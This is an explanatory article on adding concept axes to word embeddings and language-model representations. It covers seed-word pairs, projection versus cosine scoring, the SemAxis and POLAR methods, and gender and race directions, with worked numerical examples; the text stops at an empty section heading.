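# Adding User-Defined Axes to a Pretrained Representation and Testing What They Mean

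## Word vectors, directions and what it means to add a dimension

A user-defined axis is a direction that a person has named after a concept, in the space where a trained model places words, texts or images. To build an axis for danger, someone might choose a few words for safe things and a few for dangerous things, compute the direction from the safe words to the dangerous ones, and measure how far along it *horse*, *tiger* and every other word lie. The chosen words are called seed words, and the ends of the axis are called poles. Sociologists have built axes for affluence, education, health and morality, and language model researchers compute similar directions inside the models.

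During training, a model learns a representation of each word, also called an embedding. This is a vector, or list of numbers, that gives the word a position in a space, much as coordinates give a place its position on a map. Word vectors usually contain between 50 and 500 numbers, according to *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis* (Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley, 2024), an introduction to these methods for social scientists.

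### Learning vectors from neighbouring words

The two best-known methods for making word vectors both rely on the observation that words with similar meanings tend to occur near the same other words. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced one of them, Google's word2vec, which has two forms. Skip-gram learns to predict the words around each word in a text, up to ten places away in the original experiments. The continuous bag-of-words model averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the one in the middle.

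In a common variant of skip-gram, every word has two vectors, one for its role as the middle word and one for its role as a neighbour. The vectors start as random numbers. The algorithm then adjusts them pair by pair, so that the vectors match a little better for words that occur together and a little worse for words paired at random. After enough text, words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors.

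GloVe, the other method, first counts how often words occur near each other and then fits vectors to those counts. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) explained it with the words *ice* and *steam*. In a corpus of six billion words, *solid* made up 8.9 times as large a share of the neighbours of *ice* as of the neighbours of *steam*. For *gas* the ratio was 0.085. For *water*, which goes with both, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, it was close to 1. GloVe fits the vectors so that the match between two words is close to the logarithm of their co-occurrence count, apart from a constant for each word. Because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, subtracting the vector of *steam* from the vector of *ice* gives a vector whose matches reflect the logarithms of these ratios. Its match should be about 2.2 with the neighbour vector of *solid*, −2.5 with *gas*, 0.3 with *water*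 and almost 0 with *fashion*, apart from a constant that is the same for all four.

That subtraction already gives a small axis from *steam* to *ice*. It measures how much more often a word occurs near *ice* than near *steam*, which may or may not match the physical property a user has in mind. The most famous word2vec result also uses subtraction. In it, *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands nearest to *queen*, provided the search excludes the three input words.

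### Directions, and why coordinates have no names

The "match" between two vectors is their dot product. It multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the results:

w · a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The length of a vector, written ‖a‖, is the square root of its dot product with itself. Dividing a vector by its length leaves its direction:

direction of a = a / ‖a‖

Dividing a dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction):

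cos(w, a) = (w · a) / (‖w‖ ‖a‖)

Projection drops a perpendicular from the word's point onto the line of the axis. Stoltz and colleagues compare the result to the shadow a flashlight casts on a wall. The signed distance from the origin to the foot of the perpendicular is the word's projection score:

score(w) = (w · a) / ‖a‖

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the axis is (3, 4), with length 5, and a word is at (2, 1). The dot product is 10, the projection score is 2 and the cosine is about 0.89. A word at (4, 2) has the same cosine but a projection score of 4. Ranking words by cosine and by projection score can therefore give different orders, because only the cosine removes the effect of the word vector's length.

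A quarter-turn of the whole plane moves each point (x, y) to (−y, x). The axis becomes (−4, 3) and the word becomes (−1, 2). Every coordinate has changed, but the dot product is still 4 + 6 = 10, and the lengths, cosines, distances and projection scores are also unchanged. The training objective has the same value in both orientations. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) proved this for skip-gram in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*. Skip-gram's objective depends only on dot products between word vectors and neighbour vectors, so with K numbers per word there are K × K ways of varying the coordinates that leave the fit to the text unchanged.

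*Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) shows that some of those variations stretch the space as well as rotate it, and that stretching changes the distances between words. A penalty on large vectors removes the stretching but leaves the rotations. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (Zobnin, 2017) points out that training the same model twice may produce completely different coordinates, and that if the cosines between words nearly agree, the two sets of vectors are nearly rotated copies of each other. "Coordinate 80" therefore has no meaning that would carry over from one training run to the next. GloVe's coordinates do show some visible regularity, but the Stanford NLP Group, which maintains the vectors, describes it as a trend that follows word frequency and is unlikely to have a linguistic origin.

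A user-defined axis does not have this problem because the user builds it from word vectors. When the space rotates, the axis rotates with the words, so every word's score on the axis stays the same.

### One vector per word, or one per occurrence

Word2vec and GloVe give each word a single vector, so the *bank* of a river and the *bank* that lends money have the same vector. A modern language model also starts with a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word, but then passes these vectors through layers that mix in information from the surrounding text. A vector computed at one of these layers is called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, every hidden state above the input includes information from all the preceding words, as *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) notes in explaining why it compared layer 0 with layer 20.

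*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how much of a word's representation stays fixed across contexts in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, the leading language models of the time. For each word, the study collected hidden states from many different sentences and calculated the largest share of their variation that one fixed vector could explain. The average was under 5 percent in every layer of all three models, after a correction for the tendency of hidden states to crowd into a narrow cone. In GPT-2's last layer, two words picked at random had a cosine close to 1, so a high cosine between hidden states must be compared with the cosine for random words before it can be taken as a sign of similarity.

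Later work separates the fixed part of a word's representation from the part that varies. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the average hidden state of a word in a grammatical role, such as *walk* used as a verb, into a component for *walk* in any role, a component for verbs in general, and a remainder specific to *walk* as a verb. They found the remainder in all six pretrained models they examined, and it grew from layer to layer. The meaning of a single occurrence also shifts as the sentence continues. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, recomputed a word's vector in RoBERTa each time they added another word to the sentence. A classifier trained on the resulting sequence of shifts could distinguish sentences that mislead the reader from matched sentences that do not, but its accuracy fell sharply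 when they shuffled the sequence.

So an axis among hidden states depends on which layer and which sentences one uses, choices that do not arise with fixed vectors. A common workaround is to average a word's hidden states over many natural sentences and treat the average as its vector. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) uses this method among others. It works better than one might expect from the 5 percent figure, since Ethayarajh found that fixed vectors derived from hidden states beat GloVe on many standard word tests.

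Fixed word vectors are also still in use. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) retrained GloVe on newer text, partly because the 2014 vectors had no entry for *covid*, and they list interpretability among the reasons people still use such vectors. Fixed vectors are attractive for building an axis because each word has exactly one score on it.

### The semantic differential

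The idea of placing words between opposites is much older than word vectors. In 1957 the psychologists Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described a survey method called the semantic differential. Respondents rate a word on a set of seven-point scales, each running between two opposites such as *good* and *bad*, *dirty* and *clean*, or *big* and *small*. The middle point is for a word that leans neither way. Averaging over respondents gives the word a position on every scale, and the list of these positions is a vector whose coordinates are named from the start. The method also worked for paintings, sculptures and sonar signals, and a few broad factors lay behind most of the ratings.

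Most user-defined axes copy this design. They keep the opposites but replace the respondents with a calculation, which can easily score all of the roughly 1.3 million words in one of the new GloVe vocabularies on a single axis. A respondent reads the words *dirty* and *clean* and answers a question about dirt, but the calculation uses only the vectors of the seed words, so a user could rename the axis afterwards without changing any score.

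### Three senses of "adding a dimension"

At its simplest, adding a dimension means computing a projection score for each word. The vectors keep their 300 numbers, and the scores form a new column in a table. The space has no more dimensions than before, because each score is a weighted sum of numbers already in the word's vector. The score compares words along only one direction. Stoltz and colleagues point out that *horse* and *tiger* can be close together on an axis from small to big but far apart in the full space. They also note that the only limit on such directions is the words available to define them.

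A user can also replace the coordinates altogether by choosing many axes, scoring every word on all of them, and keeping only the scores. POLAR does this with pairs of opposites. The new coordinates are readable, but the change can damage the geometry. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, tried a simple version on GloVe, using the average vectors of 300 word groups from Roget's Thesaurus as the new axes. An automatic measure of how well each coordinate matches a human word category rose from 29 to 65. However, accuracy on semantic analogy questions fell from 79 percent to 12 percent, probably because the averages are not at right angles to one another, so the change of coordinates stretches the space instead of only rotating it.

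The phrase can also mean retraining the model so that a coordinate represents a concept from the start, as Şenel and colleagues proposed. They assigned one thesaurus concept to each of GloVe's 300 coordinates and added a term to the training objective that penalises a word in a concept's group for having a low value on that concept's coordinate. The extra term acts directly on fewer than 0.05 percent of the model's numbers, but the ordinary GloVe objective moves related words in the same direction. Five people were then asked to pick the odd word out of five, where four had high values on a coordinate and one had a low value. They averaged 28 percent correct with ordinary GloVe and 71 percent with the retrained version, compared with 20 percent for guessing, while overall analogy accuracy stayed at 71 percent. Hurtado Bodell, Arvidsson and Magnusson (2019), in *Interpretable Word Embeddings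 via Informative Priors*, used a statistical method for a similar purpose. In one version, they held chosen words such as *man* and *woman* near +1 and −1 on a single coordinate during training. Across three corpora and two concepts, their approach generally placed new words on the correct side at least as often as an axis computed by subtraction after training, with one exception.

Retraining requires the training text and computing time, and it produces a different model. Reading off a score and re-expressing the space require neither text nor training and leave the pretrained representation fixed, so a user can try out a new concept in minutes.

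Any list of 300 numbers, even a random one, has a dot product with every word's vector, so it can be used to rank the whole vocabulary. The ranking will usually look orderly. On any axis, the gap between two words' scores can't exceed the distance between their points, so words with similar vectors end up near each other in the list. For example, when Şenel and colleagues used 300 randomly chosen words as the new coordinates, their automatic measure of interpretability still rose from 29 to 48.

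Even a carefully chosen concept can produce an axis that mixes unrelated meanings. The coordinate trained to represent taste has *aesthetic*, *elegance* and *connoisseur* among its highest-ranked words, but also *Warsaw* and *Kraków*, because *polish* in lower case can mean either refinement or the nationality. Someone who saw only the first few of those words would have had no reason to doubt the label. Any vector can be used to rank every word, so a ranking alone is not evidence that the axis means what its label says.

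## Building an axis from opposite words

To build an axis, a user usually chooses pairs of opposite words, subtracts one word's vector from the other's in each pair, averages the differences, and scores other words on the result. The user makes several choices along the way, and each can change the scores.

### Four seed words and two animals

Suppose a user wants an axis between safe and dangerous, in a small space where each word has only two numbers. *Safe* is at (2, 1), *dangerous* at (−1, 0), *harmless* at (1, 2) and *deadly* at (−2, 2). Subtracting the dangerous word from the safe word in each seed pair gives two difference vectors:

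safe − dangerous = (2, 1) − (−1, 0) = (3, 1)

harmless − deadly = (1, 2) − (−2, 2) = (3, 0)

The axis is their average, (3, 0.5), with a length of about 3.04. *Tiger*, at (−2, 1), has a dot product of −5.5 with the axis, so its projection score is about −1.81. *Dolphin*, at (1, 1), has a dot product of 3.5 and a score of about 1.15. *Dolphin* scores toward the safe end and *tiger* toward the dangerous end, although neither was a seed word. Subtracting in the other order would only reverse the signs of the scores.

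For n seed pairs, with p for the word at one pole and q for its opposite, the formula is:

a = [(p₁ − q₁) + (p₂ − q₂) + … + (pₙ − qₙ)] / n

### Why one pole is not enough

Measuring how close each word is to the average of a few danger words may not separate danger from safety, because opposites tend to have similar vectors. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates this with the sentences *the water is hot* and *the water is cold*. Both adjectives fit the same sentence, so a model that learns from neighbouring words places them close together. *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019) reports that the words nearest to *small* in GloVe include *large* and *big* as well as *tiny* and *little*.

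Stoltz and colleagues give the example of poverty. The average of *poor* and *impoverished* will probably lie close to *rich*, because people use words such as *money* when they write about either poverty or wealth. Closeness to that average shows that a word relates to how much money people have, but doesn't reliably show whether they have a lot or a little.

Subtraction removes what the two poles share. If every word in the safe-to-dangerous example gets a third number, 10, the cosine between *safe* and *dangerous* rises from −0.89 to 0.95, so the two words look almost alike. But their difference is (3, 1, 0), so both animals keep the same scores.

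Bux, Rios and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Agree on the Affective Qualities of Shape?*, give this cancellation as a reason for subtracting. Using models that place words and images in the same space, they built each axis from one pair of adjectives, such as *modern* and *traditional*, and scored pictures of plain grey chairs, bottles and other objects on it. They left out pairs such as *comfortable* and *uncomfortable* because the models give both words nearly the same vector. Subtracting two such vectors leaves little, and accidental differences can make up much of what remains.

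The opposite also helps define the concept. Bux and colleagues paired *elegant* with *messy*, which makes tidiness part of elegance. Pairing it with *clumsy* would have given a different axis under the same name.

Some concepts have no opposite. For each of the five senses, Stoltz and colleagues averaged the vectors for a few words, such as *smell*, *nose* and *aroma*, and subtracted the average for the other senses. They then took the 80 words that people had rated highest for each sense, excluding those used to build the axis, and checked whether they ranked in the top 30 percent of a two-million-word vocabulary on that axis. All the words for hearing and smell did, as did 84.5 percent of those for touch. A smell axis built this way measures smell in contrast to the other four senses, so its direction depends on what the user chooses as the contrast.

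### Pairs, groups and lengths

A user can also average each pole first and then subtract. In the example, the two safe words average (1.5, 1.5) and the two dangerous words average (−1.5, 1), so the difference is again (3, 0.5). The two methods always agree if every seed belongs to exactly one pair and the user averages the plain differences, because the order of the additions and subtractions does not matter.

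The choice of partners therefore does not affect the average either. Pairing *safe* with *deadly* and *harmless* with *dangerous* gives differences of (4, −1) and (2, 2), which still average (3, 0.5). So a user who subtracts group averages can use a different number of words for each pole and need not find an exact opposite for each word. Matched pairs, however, let the user check whether the differences point in the same direction.

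The agreement no longer holds if the user normalises each difference, dividing it by its length before averaging. Every pair then has the same weight, and the result depends on how the words are paired. In the example, normalising the original pairs barely changes the scores, because their differences have similar lengths. If the user adds a third pair with a difference of (0, 9), the plain average becomes (2, 3.33), which points 59 degrees away from the horizontal, because the one long difference outweighs the two short ones. With normalising, the angle is 34 degrees. Normalising helps if the third difference is long because the words differ in some unrelated way, but hurts if it is long because the pair captures the concept especially well.

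Even closely related studies vary in whether they normalise the differences between opposite words' vectors. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, normalised the differences of ten pairs per concept, using the fixed input vectors of current language models. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) also used ten pairs per concept, but it used hidden states from inside Llama models and averaged the differences without normalising them.

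Words can be scored on the axis by projection or by cosine, which ignores the length of a word's vector. The tiger's projection (−1.81) is further from zero than the dolphin's (1.15), but their cosines are −0.81 and 0.81. If the user first rescales all word vectors to length 1, as many studies do, the two measures produce the same ranking.

### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) built the best-known axis of this kind in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* to find and remove gender stereotypes in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Their ten seed pairs included *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*.

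They first tested each pair separately on 100 words supplied by crowd workers that are male or female by definition, such as *waitress*. They classified each word by which member of the pair it lay closer to. This was correct for 92 percent of the words with *she* and *he*, but only 75 percent with *Mary* and *John*.

In practice, the ten differences are not parallel. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that each pair carries its own stereotypes and that chance affects the word counts of any finite text. Some seed words also have other meanings. *Man* can be an exclamation or a verb, and *grandfather*, unlike *grandmother*, can be a verb, as in *to grandfather a regulation*.

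They combined the pairs using principal component analysis instead of an average. This method finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the first principal component. For the ten gender differences, that direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than any other. When they replaced the differences with ten random vectors, the share fell gradually from one component to the next. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) averaged each gendered word's vector over 6,000 contexts in four newer language models, and the first component again dominated in all of them. For ten pairs of random words in one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, the decline was again gradual.

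Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the mean of the vectors, but the mean of the difference vectors is the axis the user wants. In the safe-to-dangerous example, subtracting the mean from (3, 1) and (3, 0) leaves (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). The first principal component is then vertical, and the tiger and the dolphin get the same score. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which all pairs differ by exactly the same vector. Averaging the differences recovers that vector perfectly, but there is no first principal component because the differences do not vary.

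Bolukbasi and colleagues avoided this problem by centring each pair on its own midpoint, which preserves the difference between the two words. *VERB* (2021), which compares ways of finding such directions, says that difference vectors need no centring. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026), however, assumes that the differences average to zero across the gender pairs, which cannot be true if they all point from one gender to the other and share a direction.

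A principal component also has no sign, so the software may return an axis that runs from dangerous to safe or the reverse. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering language models, flips the direction if the positive examples score lower on average than the negative ones.

The table shows how the two animals score under each method, using the same four seed words.

| How the axis is built | Direction | *tiger* | *dolphin* |
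|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both differences | (3, 0.5) | −1.81 | 1.15 |
| *safe* − *dangerous* only | (3, 1) | −1.58 | 1.26 |
| *harmless* − *deadly* only | (3, 0) | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| Average of normalised differences | (0.97, 0.16) | −1.81 | 1.15 |
| The same, with partners swapped | (0.84, 0.23) | −1.66 | 1.23 |
| First principal component, no centring | (0.99, 0.17) | −1.80 | 1.15 |
| First principal component, mean subtracted | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

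When the pairs agree, the uncentred component and the plain average are nearly the same. Stoltz and colleagues note that the component's main advantage is helping to show whether a single direction adequately summarises the pairs. In this example, the choice of seed pair matters more than the arithmetic, apart from the centring mistake.

### SemAxis and the choice of seeds

Picking ten pairs by hand is practical for one concept but not for hundreds. *SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) therefore took pairs of opposites from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words. It kept the pairs that most crowd workers accepted as real opposites and removed those that largely duplicated another axis. That left 732 axes, such as *clean* to *dirty* and *respectful* to *disrespectful*. To build each axis, SemAxis subtracts the average word vector at one pole from the average at the other. It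 scores a word by the cosine between its vector and the axis.

An and colleagues also measured how much an axis depends on its seed words. They combined ten positive and ten negative words into 100 pairs, built a sentiment axis from each pair, and tested it on words that people had already labelled as positive or negative. They scored each axis by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive word above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 50 percent for guessing. The average was 78.2 percent, but the axis from *good* and *bad* scored 92.4, while the one from *happy* and *evil* scored only 67.2. *Happy* describes a feeling and *evil* a moral judgment, so they are not really opposites, and the difference between them includes that contrast as well as sentiment.

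SemAxis enlarges each pole to make an axis less dependent on two words. It averages each seed word's vector with the vectors of its closest words, ten of them in this test. This raised the average score from 78.2 to 80.6 and the worst score from 67.2 to above 71. The gain was modest compared with the effect of choosing good seeds, since *good* and *bad* alone scored almost 12 points higher than the average enlarged axis. The most extreme words are not the best seeds. When An and colleagues built axes from the highest- and lowest-rated words in two existing sentiment dictionaries, the axes scored 77.8 and 67.5. With the ten hand-picked words at each pole, SemAxis scored 92.2, slightly better than three more complicated methods.

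Enlarging the poles with nearest neighbours can add a word to the wrong pole, because opposites lie close together. The nearest neighbours of *small*, for example, include *large*. A word added to both poles cancels in the subtraction if the poles are the same size, but a word added only to the wrong pole pulls the two together. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman, 2022) cites the SemAxis pair *green* and *experienced*, where the nearest neighbours of *green* include *red* but not *inexperienced*.

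An and colleagues used their axes to compare online communities. They trained vectors on Reddit comments, then continued the training separately on a forum for supporters of Donald Trump and one for supporters of Bernie Sanders. To their surprise, *immigration* scored as more positive among the Trump supporters. They read the comments and found that these users often said they agreed with or supported a ban on immigration. The approving words were close enough to *immigration* to raise its score, even though they referred to the ban.

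### Words with several senses

*Green* failed as a seed because its single vector mixes the colour meaning with the meaning "inexperienced". With a model that computes a new vector for each occurrence of a word, the user can avoid this problem by choosing which sentences the seed vectors come from.

Engler, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *SensePOLAR*, built axes from 1,763 pairs of opposite word senses instead of opposite words. WordNet, a dictionary database, lists each sense of a word separately and gives example sentences for many of them. To represent *right* in the sense of direction, the method runs sentences such as *A strange sound came from the right side* through the language model BERT and averages the vectors of *right*. It does the same for *left*, then subtracts one average from the other to get the axis. *Right* in the sense of correct gets its own vector, which is paired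 with *wrong*. One good example sentence was usually enough, though more made the result steadier.

The method can separate *black* and *white* as colours from *black* and *white* as ethnicities. *Coal* and *milk* were far apart on the colour axis but close to neutral on the ethnicity axis. The researchers also showed people the ten axes on which an ambiguous word scored most strongly and asked which of two senses the word had in its sentence. People chose the correct sense about 95 percent of the time, but the researchers had picked the words by hand. Rare senses and poor example sentences gave worse results.

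Lucy and colleagues instead selected sentences that distinguish one pole from the other. *The water is hot* is a bad choice because *cold* would fit just as well. For each adjective, they collected up to 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, hid the adjective, and had BERT estimate how likely its synonyms and antonyms were to fill the gap. They discarded every sentence in which the antonyms were more likely on average, and kept the 100 in which the synonyms were most likely. They used the adjective's vectors in those sentences to build its pole.

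They started with 723 axes from WordNet, with nearly ten adjectives at each pole on average. They counted an axis as consistent if adjectives left out of the calculation landed, on average, on their own side. When they rescaled every coordinate to have the same spread, using the selected sentences instead of random ones raised the number of consistent axes from 468 to 512. GloVe, which needs no sentences, gave 503. The selected sentences had a larger advantage over GloVe when three students ranked five methods by how well the resulting axes described groups of occupations, with an average rank of 2.0 compared with 3.5 for GloVe.

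Newer models have made much of this work unnecessary. In *ADAPTIVE AXES*, Zeng, Jin and Voigt (2024) embedded the same adjectives, without any sentences around them, using a text-embedding model built on Mistral-7B, and got 712 consistent axes. Such models also accept phrases, so a pole can be *peaceful protests* or *military intervention*.

Zeng and colleagues also criticised the WordNet poles as too broad. One axis has *animal* and *sensual* at one end, and *rational* and *psychogenic* at the other. A smaller model initially had 603 consistent axes, and removing words to push the poles as far apart as possible raised the number to 641. When they instead asked a language model to remove unsuitable words, the number fell to 537. The comparison may be biased towards the first method, because the test favours well-separated poles and that method is designed to produce them.

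An axis can pick up loose associations even when the right word senses are chosen. SensePOLAR placed *doctor* strongly toward *guilty* on the innocent–guilty axis, perhaps because guilty doctors are more newsworthy. Lucy and colleagues found health occupations close to *unhealthy*, presumably because doctors and nurses work with sick people.

### When one pole is the default

Subtracting one pole from the other treats them symmetrically. Many users also read zero as neutral and assume that words on either side lean toward the nearer pole. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) tested these assumptions on axes for race. Sociologists have long argued that whiteness is an unmarked default in many Western societies, so writers mention when a person is Black but describe white people simply as people. If so, ordinary words might lie closer to the white pole regardless of their meaning.

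The study built its axes by subtracting the average vector of European names from that of African names. The names came from earlier work that had checked them against human ratings and with PairDir, which measures how closely seed pairs agree in direction. The researchers then scored 180 everyday words in three sets of vectors, trained on Google News, South African news, and Wiki-News, a mixture of Wikipedia and other text.

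In Wiki-News, at least 99 percent of the everyday words fell on the European side, with average scores between −0.24 and −0.31. The other two sets leaned slightly the same way, averaging about −0.04 when all the names were combined. The researchers had expected the general-purpose vectors to be the most balanced. They tested whether a few names caused the lean by rebuilding the combined axis 1,000 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the names. The lean toward the European side appeared every time.

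The evidence that whiteness itself is the cause is weaker. The five people who rated the everyday words for racial associations agreed no better than chance. The words were also common. With rare words instead, the lean remained strong in Wiki-News but almost disappeared in the South African vectors, and in Google News it mostly shifted slightly toward the African names. Word frequency therefore has some influence on the result, although it explained less than 17 percent of the variation among the original words.

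A score of zero means only that a word's vector is at a right angle to the axis, so zero can't be assumed to be the neutral point. In the safe-to-dangerous example, the point halfway between the averages of the two poles scores 0.21. On the gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues found both *male* and *female* on the female side, with *female* further along. They speculated that people may write *male* mainly in phrases such as *male nurse*, where it marks an exception.

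Adding the same vector to every word changes all projection scores by the same amount, so it does not affect comparisons between words. A user can still tell whether *nurse* lies further toward the female pole than *engineer*, but needs a baseline to tell whether *nurse* leans female at all. Engler and colleagues use the average word as that baseline and subtract it before they interpret any scores.

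The poles can also have unequal influence, and this does affect the ranking. With A and E for the averages of the African and European names, the dot product with the axis splits into two parts:

w · (A − E) = w · A − w · E

If w · A varies much more from word to word than w · E, the score mostly reflects closeness to the African names. For example, if w · A has three times the standard deviation of w · E and the two are uncorrelated, w · A accounts for 90 percent of the variance in the scores. *Whose Centre Holds?* found such imbalances in two of its three sets of vectors. Closeness to the African names predicted the scores much better in Google News, while closeness to the European names did so in the South African vectors. In Wiki-News the difference was small, and which pole predicted the scores better depended on the choice of names. In 87 percent of the comparisons, the pole whose closeness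 to the everyday words varied more had more influence on the scores. A user can detect the imbalance by scoring the words against each pole separately and checking which set of scores correlates more strongly with the axis scores.

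## Using many user-chosen axes as a new set of coordinates

With enough axes, a user can replace a word's original coordinates. Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues (2020) did this for word2vec and GloVe in *The POLAR Framework*, converting each word's 300 unlabeled coordinates into as many as 1,468 labeled ones, such as *hot*–*cold*. They aimed to lose as little accuracy as possible.

### Rebuilding a word from the axes

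POLAR builds each axis from a single pair of opposites and stacks the n difference vectors, a₁ to aₙ, as the rows of a matrix D. For each word, it then finds n coordinates, e₁ to eₙ, that rebuild the word's vector w as a weighted sum of the axes:

e₁a₁ + e₂a₂ + … + eₙaₙ = w

In matrix form this is Dᵀe = w, and the solution is

e = (Dᵀ)⁺ w

The ⁺ stands for the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also works when the matrix is not square. It only has to be computed once for the whole vocabulary, which took less than five seconds for 1,468 pairs.

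Suppose the cold-to-hot axis is (2, 2), the soft-to-hard axis is (2, 0), and a word is at (1, 2). Only the cold-to-hot axis can supply the word's second number, so the sum needs one full copy of it. That makes the first number too large by 1, and subtracting half of the soft-to-hard axis corrects it:

1 × (2, 2) − 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1, 2)

The word's new coordinates are 1 and −0.5, which place it toward *hot* and slightly toward *soft*. But its projection score on the soft-to-hard axis is +1, toward *hard*. Mathew and colleagues call their transformation a projection, but solving for coordinates can put a word on the opposite side of an axis from its projection score.

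The answers differ because the two axes overlap, with an angle of 45 degrees between them. The projection score gives the word's position along soft-to-hard, regardless of the other axes. The solved coordinate gives the amount of soft-to-hard that the sum must include once cold-to-hot has contributed its share. Similarly, in regression, a variable can correlate positively with an outcome and still get a negative coefficient once a related variable is added to the model.

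When no axis is a combination of the others, the formula becomes

e = (DDᵀ)⁻¹ Dw

Dw contains the word's dot products with the axes (6 and 2 in the example), and DDᵀ contains the axes' dot products with one another. The inverse of DDᵀ corrects for overlap between the axes. If all the axes are at right angles to one another, the correction only rescales each dot product, so solving and projecting give the same ranking of words on each axis.

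When axes overlap, adding another can change a word's values on the existing ones. The table shows the same word's values as the set of axes grows. The last axis added is a dark-to-bright axis at (0, 2).

| Axes in the set | Projection score on soft-to-hard | Solved coordinate on soft-to-hard |
|---|---|---|
| soft-to-hard only | 1 | 0.5 |
| with cold-to-hot added | 1 | −0.5 |
| with dark-to-bright added as well | 1 | 0 |

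Mathew and colleagues suggest using POLAR to detect bias, and report that *nurse* has a value of −3.834 on the axis between *man* and *women*. That value depends on every other axis in the set, so adding more gendered pairs could change it even though the vector of *nurse* stays the same. To compare words on a single concept, a user should therefore project each word's vector onto that concept's axis alone.

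### Keeping the original vector

A user can also keep the original vector unchanged and append any number of projection scores to it. The scores add no information that a linear classifier can use, because it predicts from a weighted sum of the coordinates and each score is already a weighted sum of the original ones. Appending a score does change the distances between vectors, because the concept now counts twice, and the user can increase this effect by multiplying the score by a constant greater than 1.

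Rothe and Schütze (2016), in *Word Embedding Calculus in Meaningful Ultradense Subspaces*, mention appending new coordinates as an alternative but prefer to rotate the whole space. They used dictionaries of labelled words to find a rotation that gathers a word's positive or negative tone into one coordinate, and its concreteness, frequency and part of speech into a few others, leaving the rest unnamed. Because a rotation preserves every distance, the new vectors behave like the old ones when a program uses all of their coordinates. A user can also edit only the named coordinates, for example by reversing the sign of the tone coordinate to turn *hate* into *love*.

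The rotation forces the axes for the named concepts to be at right angles, which is appropriate only if the concepts are unrelated in the language. A single tone coordinate also orders words poorly between some opposites. Rothe and Schütze compared its ordering with the shades of meaning in a thesaurus and found a rank correlation of 0.84 for the range from *beautiful* to *ugly* but only 0.13 for *fat* to *skinny*, presumably because *fat* and *skinny* are both negative.

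### Fewer, about as many, or more axes than dimensions

When there are fewer axes than original dimensions, the weighted sum of the axes usually can't reproduce a word's vector exactly. The pseudoinverse then gives the closest possible match, and the new coordinates omit any part of the vector perpendicular to all the axes. For example, if soft-to-hard is the only axis, the word at (1, 2) is reconstructed as (1, 0).

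If there are more axes than dimensions and the axes cover every direction, many different sets of coordinates can rebuild the same word. The pseudoinverse gives the set with the smallest sum of squares. In the three-axis example, the coordinates 1, −0.5 and 0 still rebuild the word, but 0.5, 0 and 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares.

This rule splits a word's value among similar axes. If soft-to-hard appeared twice in a set with no other axes, each copy would get 0.25 instead of 0.5. A concept can therefore rank lower among a word's axes just because several pairs express it. POLAR's list contained near-duplicates, such as *foolish*–*intelligent* and *fool*–*smart*.

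When the number of axes is close to the number of dimensions, the axes may barely cover some directions, and rebuilding a word in those directions takes large coordinates that almost cancel. Suppose the soft-to-hard axis were (2, 1.9), nearly parallel to cold-to-hot at (2, 2). The word at (1, 2) would have coordinates of 10.5 and −10, and moving it slightly, to (1, 2.1), would change them to 11.5 and −11. Much smaller sets are less likely to contain an axis that the others almost duplicate. In much larger sets, the extra axes cover the poorly covered directions, and the smallest-total rule keeps the coordinates small.

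Mathew and colleagues found the coordinates unreliable near 300 axes and left that region out of their graphs. They mention regularisation as a possible remedy. It makes the reconstruction slightly worse but the coordinates smaller and more stable. Engler and colleagues used the same algebra with 1,763 axes for BERT's 768 dimensions, well past the unstable region.

### Choosing which axes to keep

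Mathew and colleagues took their pairs from existing collections of antonyms, which gave 1,468 unique pairs after they removed duplicates. They also tried three ways of selecting a smaller set:

- Random selection picks pairs at random from the list.
- Variance maximisation scores the whole vocabulary on every axis and keeps the axes on which the scores vary most.
- Orthogonality maximisation starts with the highest-variance axis and repeatedly adds the candidate with the lowest average dot product with the axes already chosen.

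The published formula for orthogonality maximisation uses signed dot products, so it ranks an axis pointing opposite to one already selected above an axis at a right angle to it. If the first axis is (2, 0), the formula would rank (−2, 0.1) above (0, 2), although (−2, 0.1) is almost the same axis as the first with its poles swapped. Taking the absolute values of the dot products would correct this.

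The method of selecting axes made little difference except in small sets, where random selection did worse than the other two methods. About 400 axes were enough to come close to the original vectors' results on most tasks. Several tasks needed fewer, and word analogies needed about 600.

### POLAR's results

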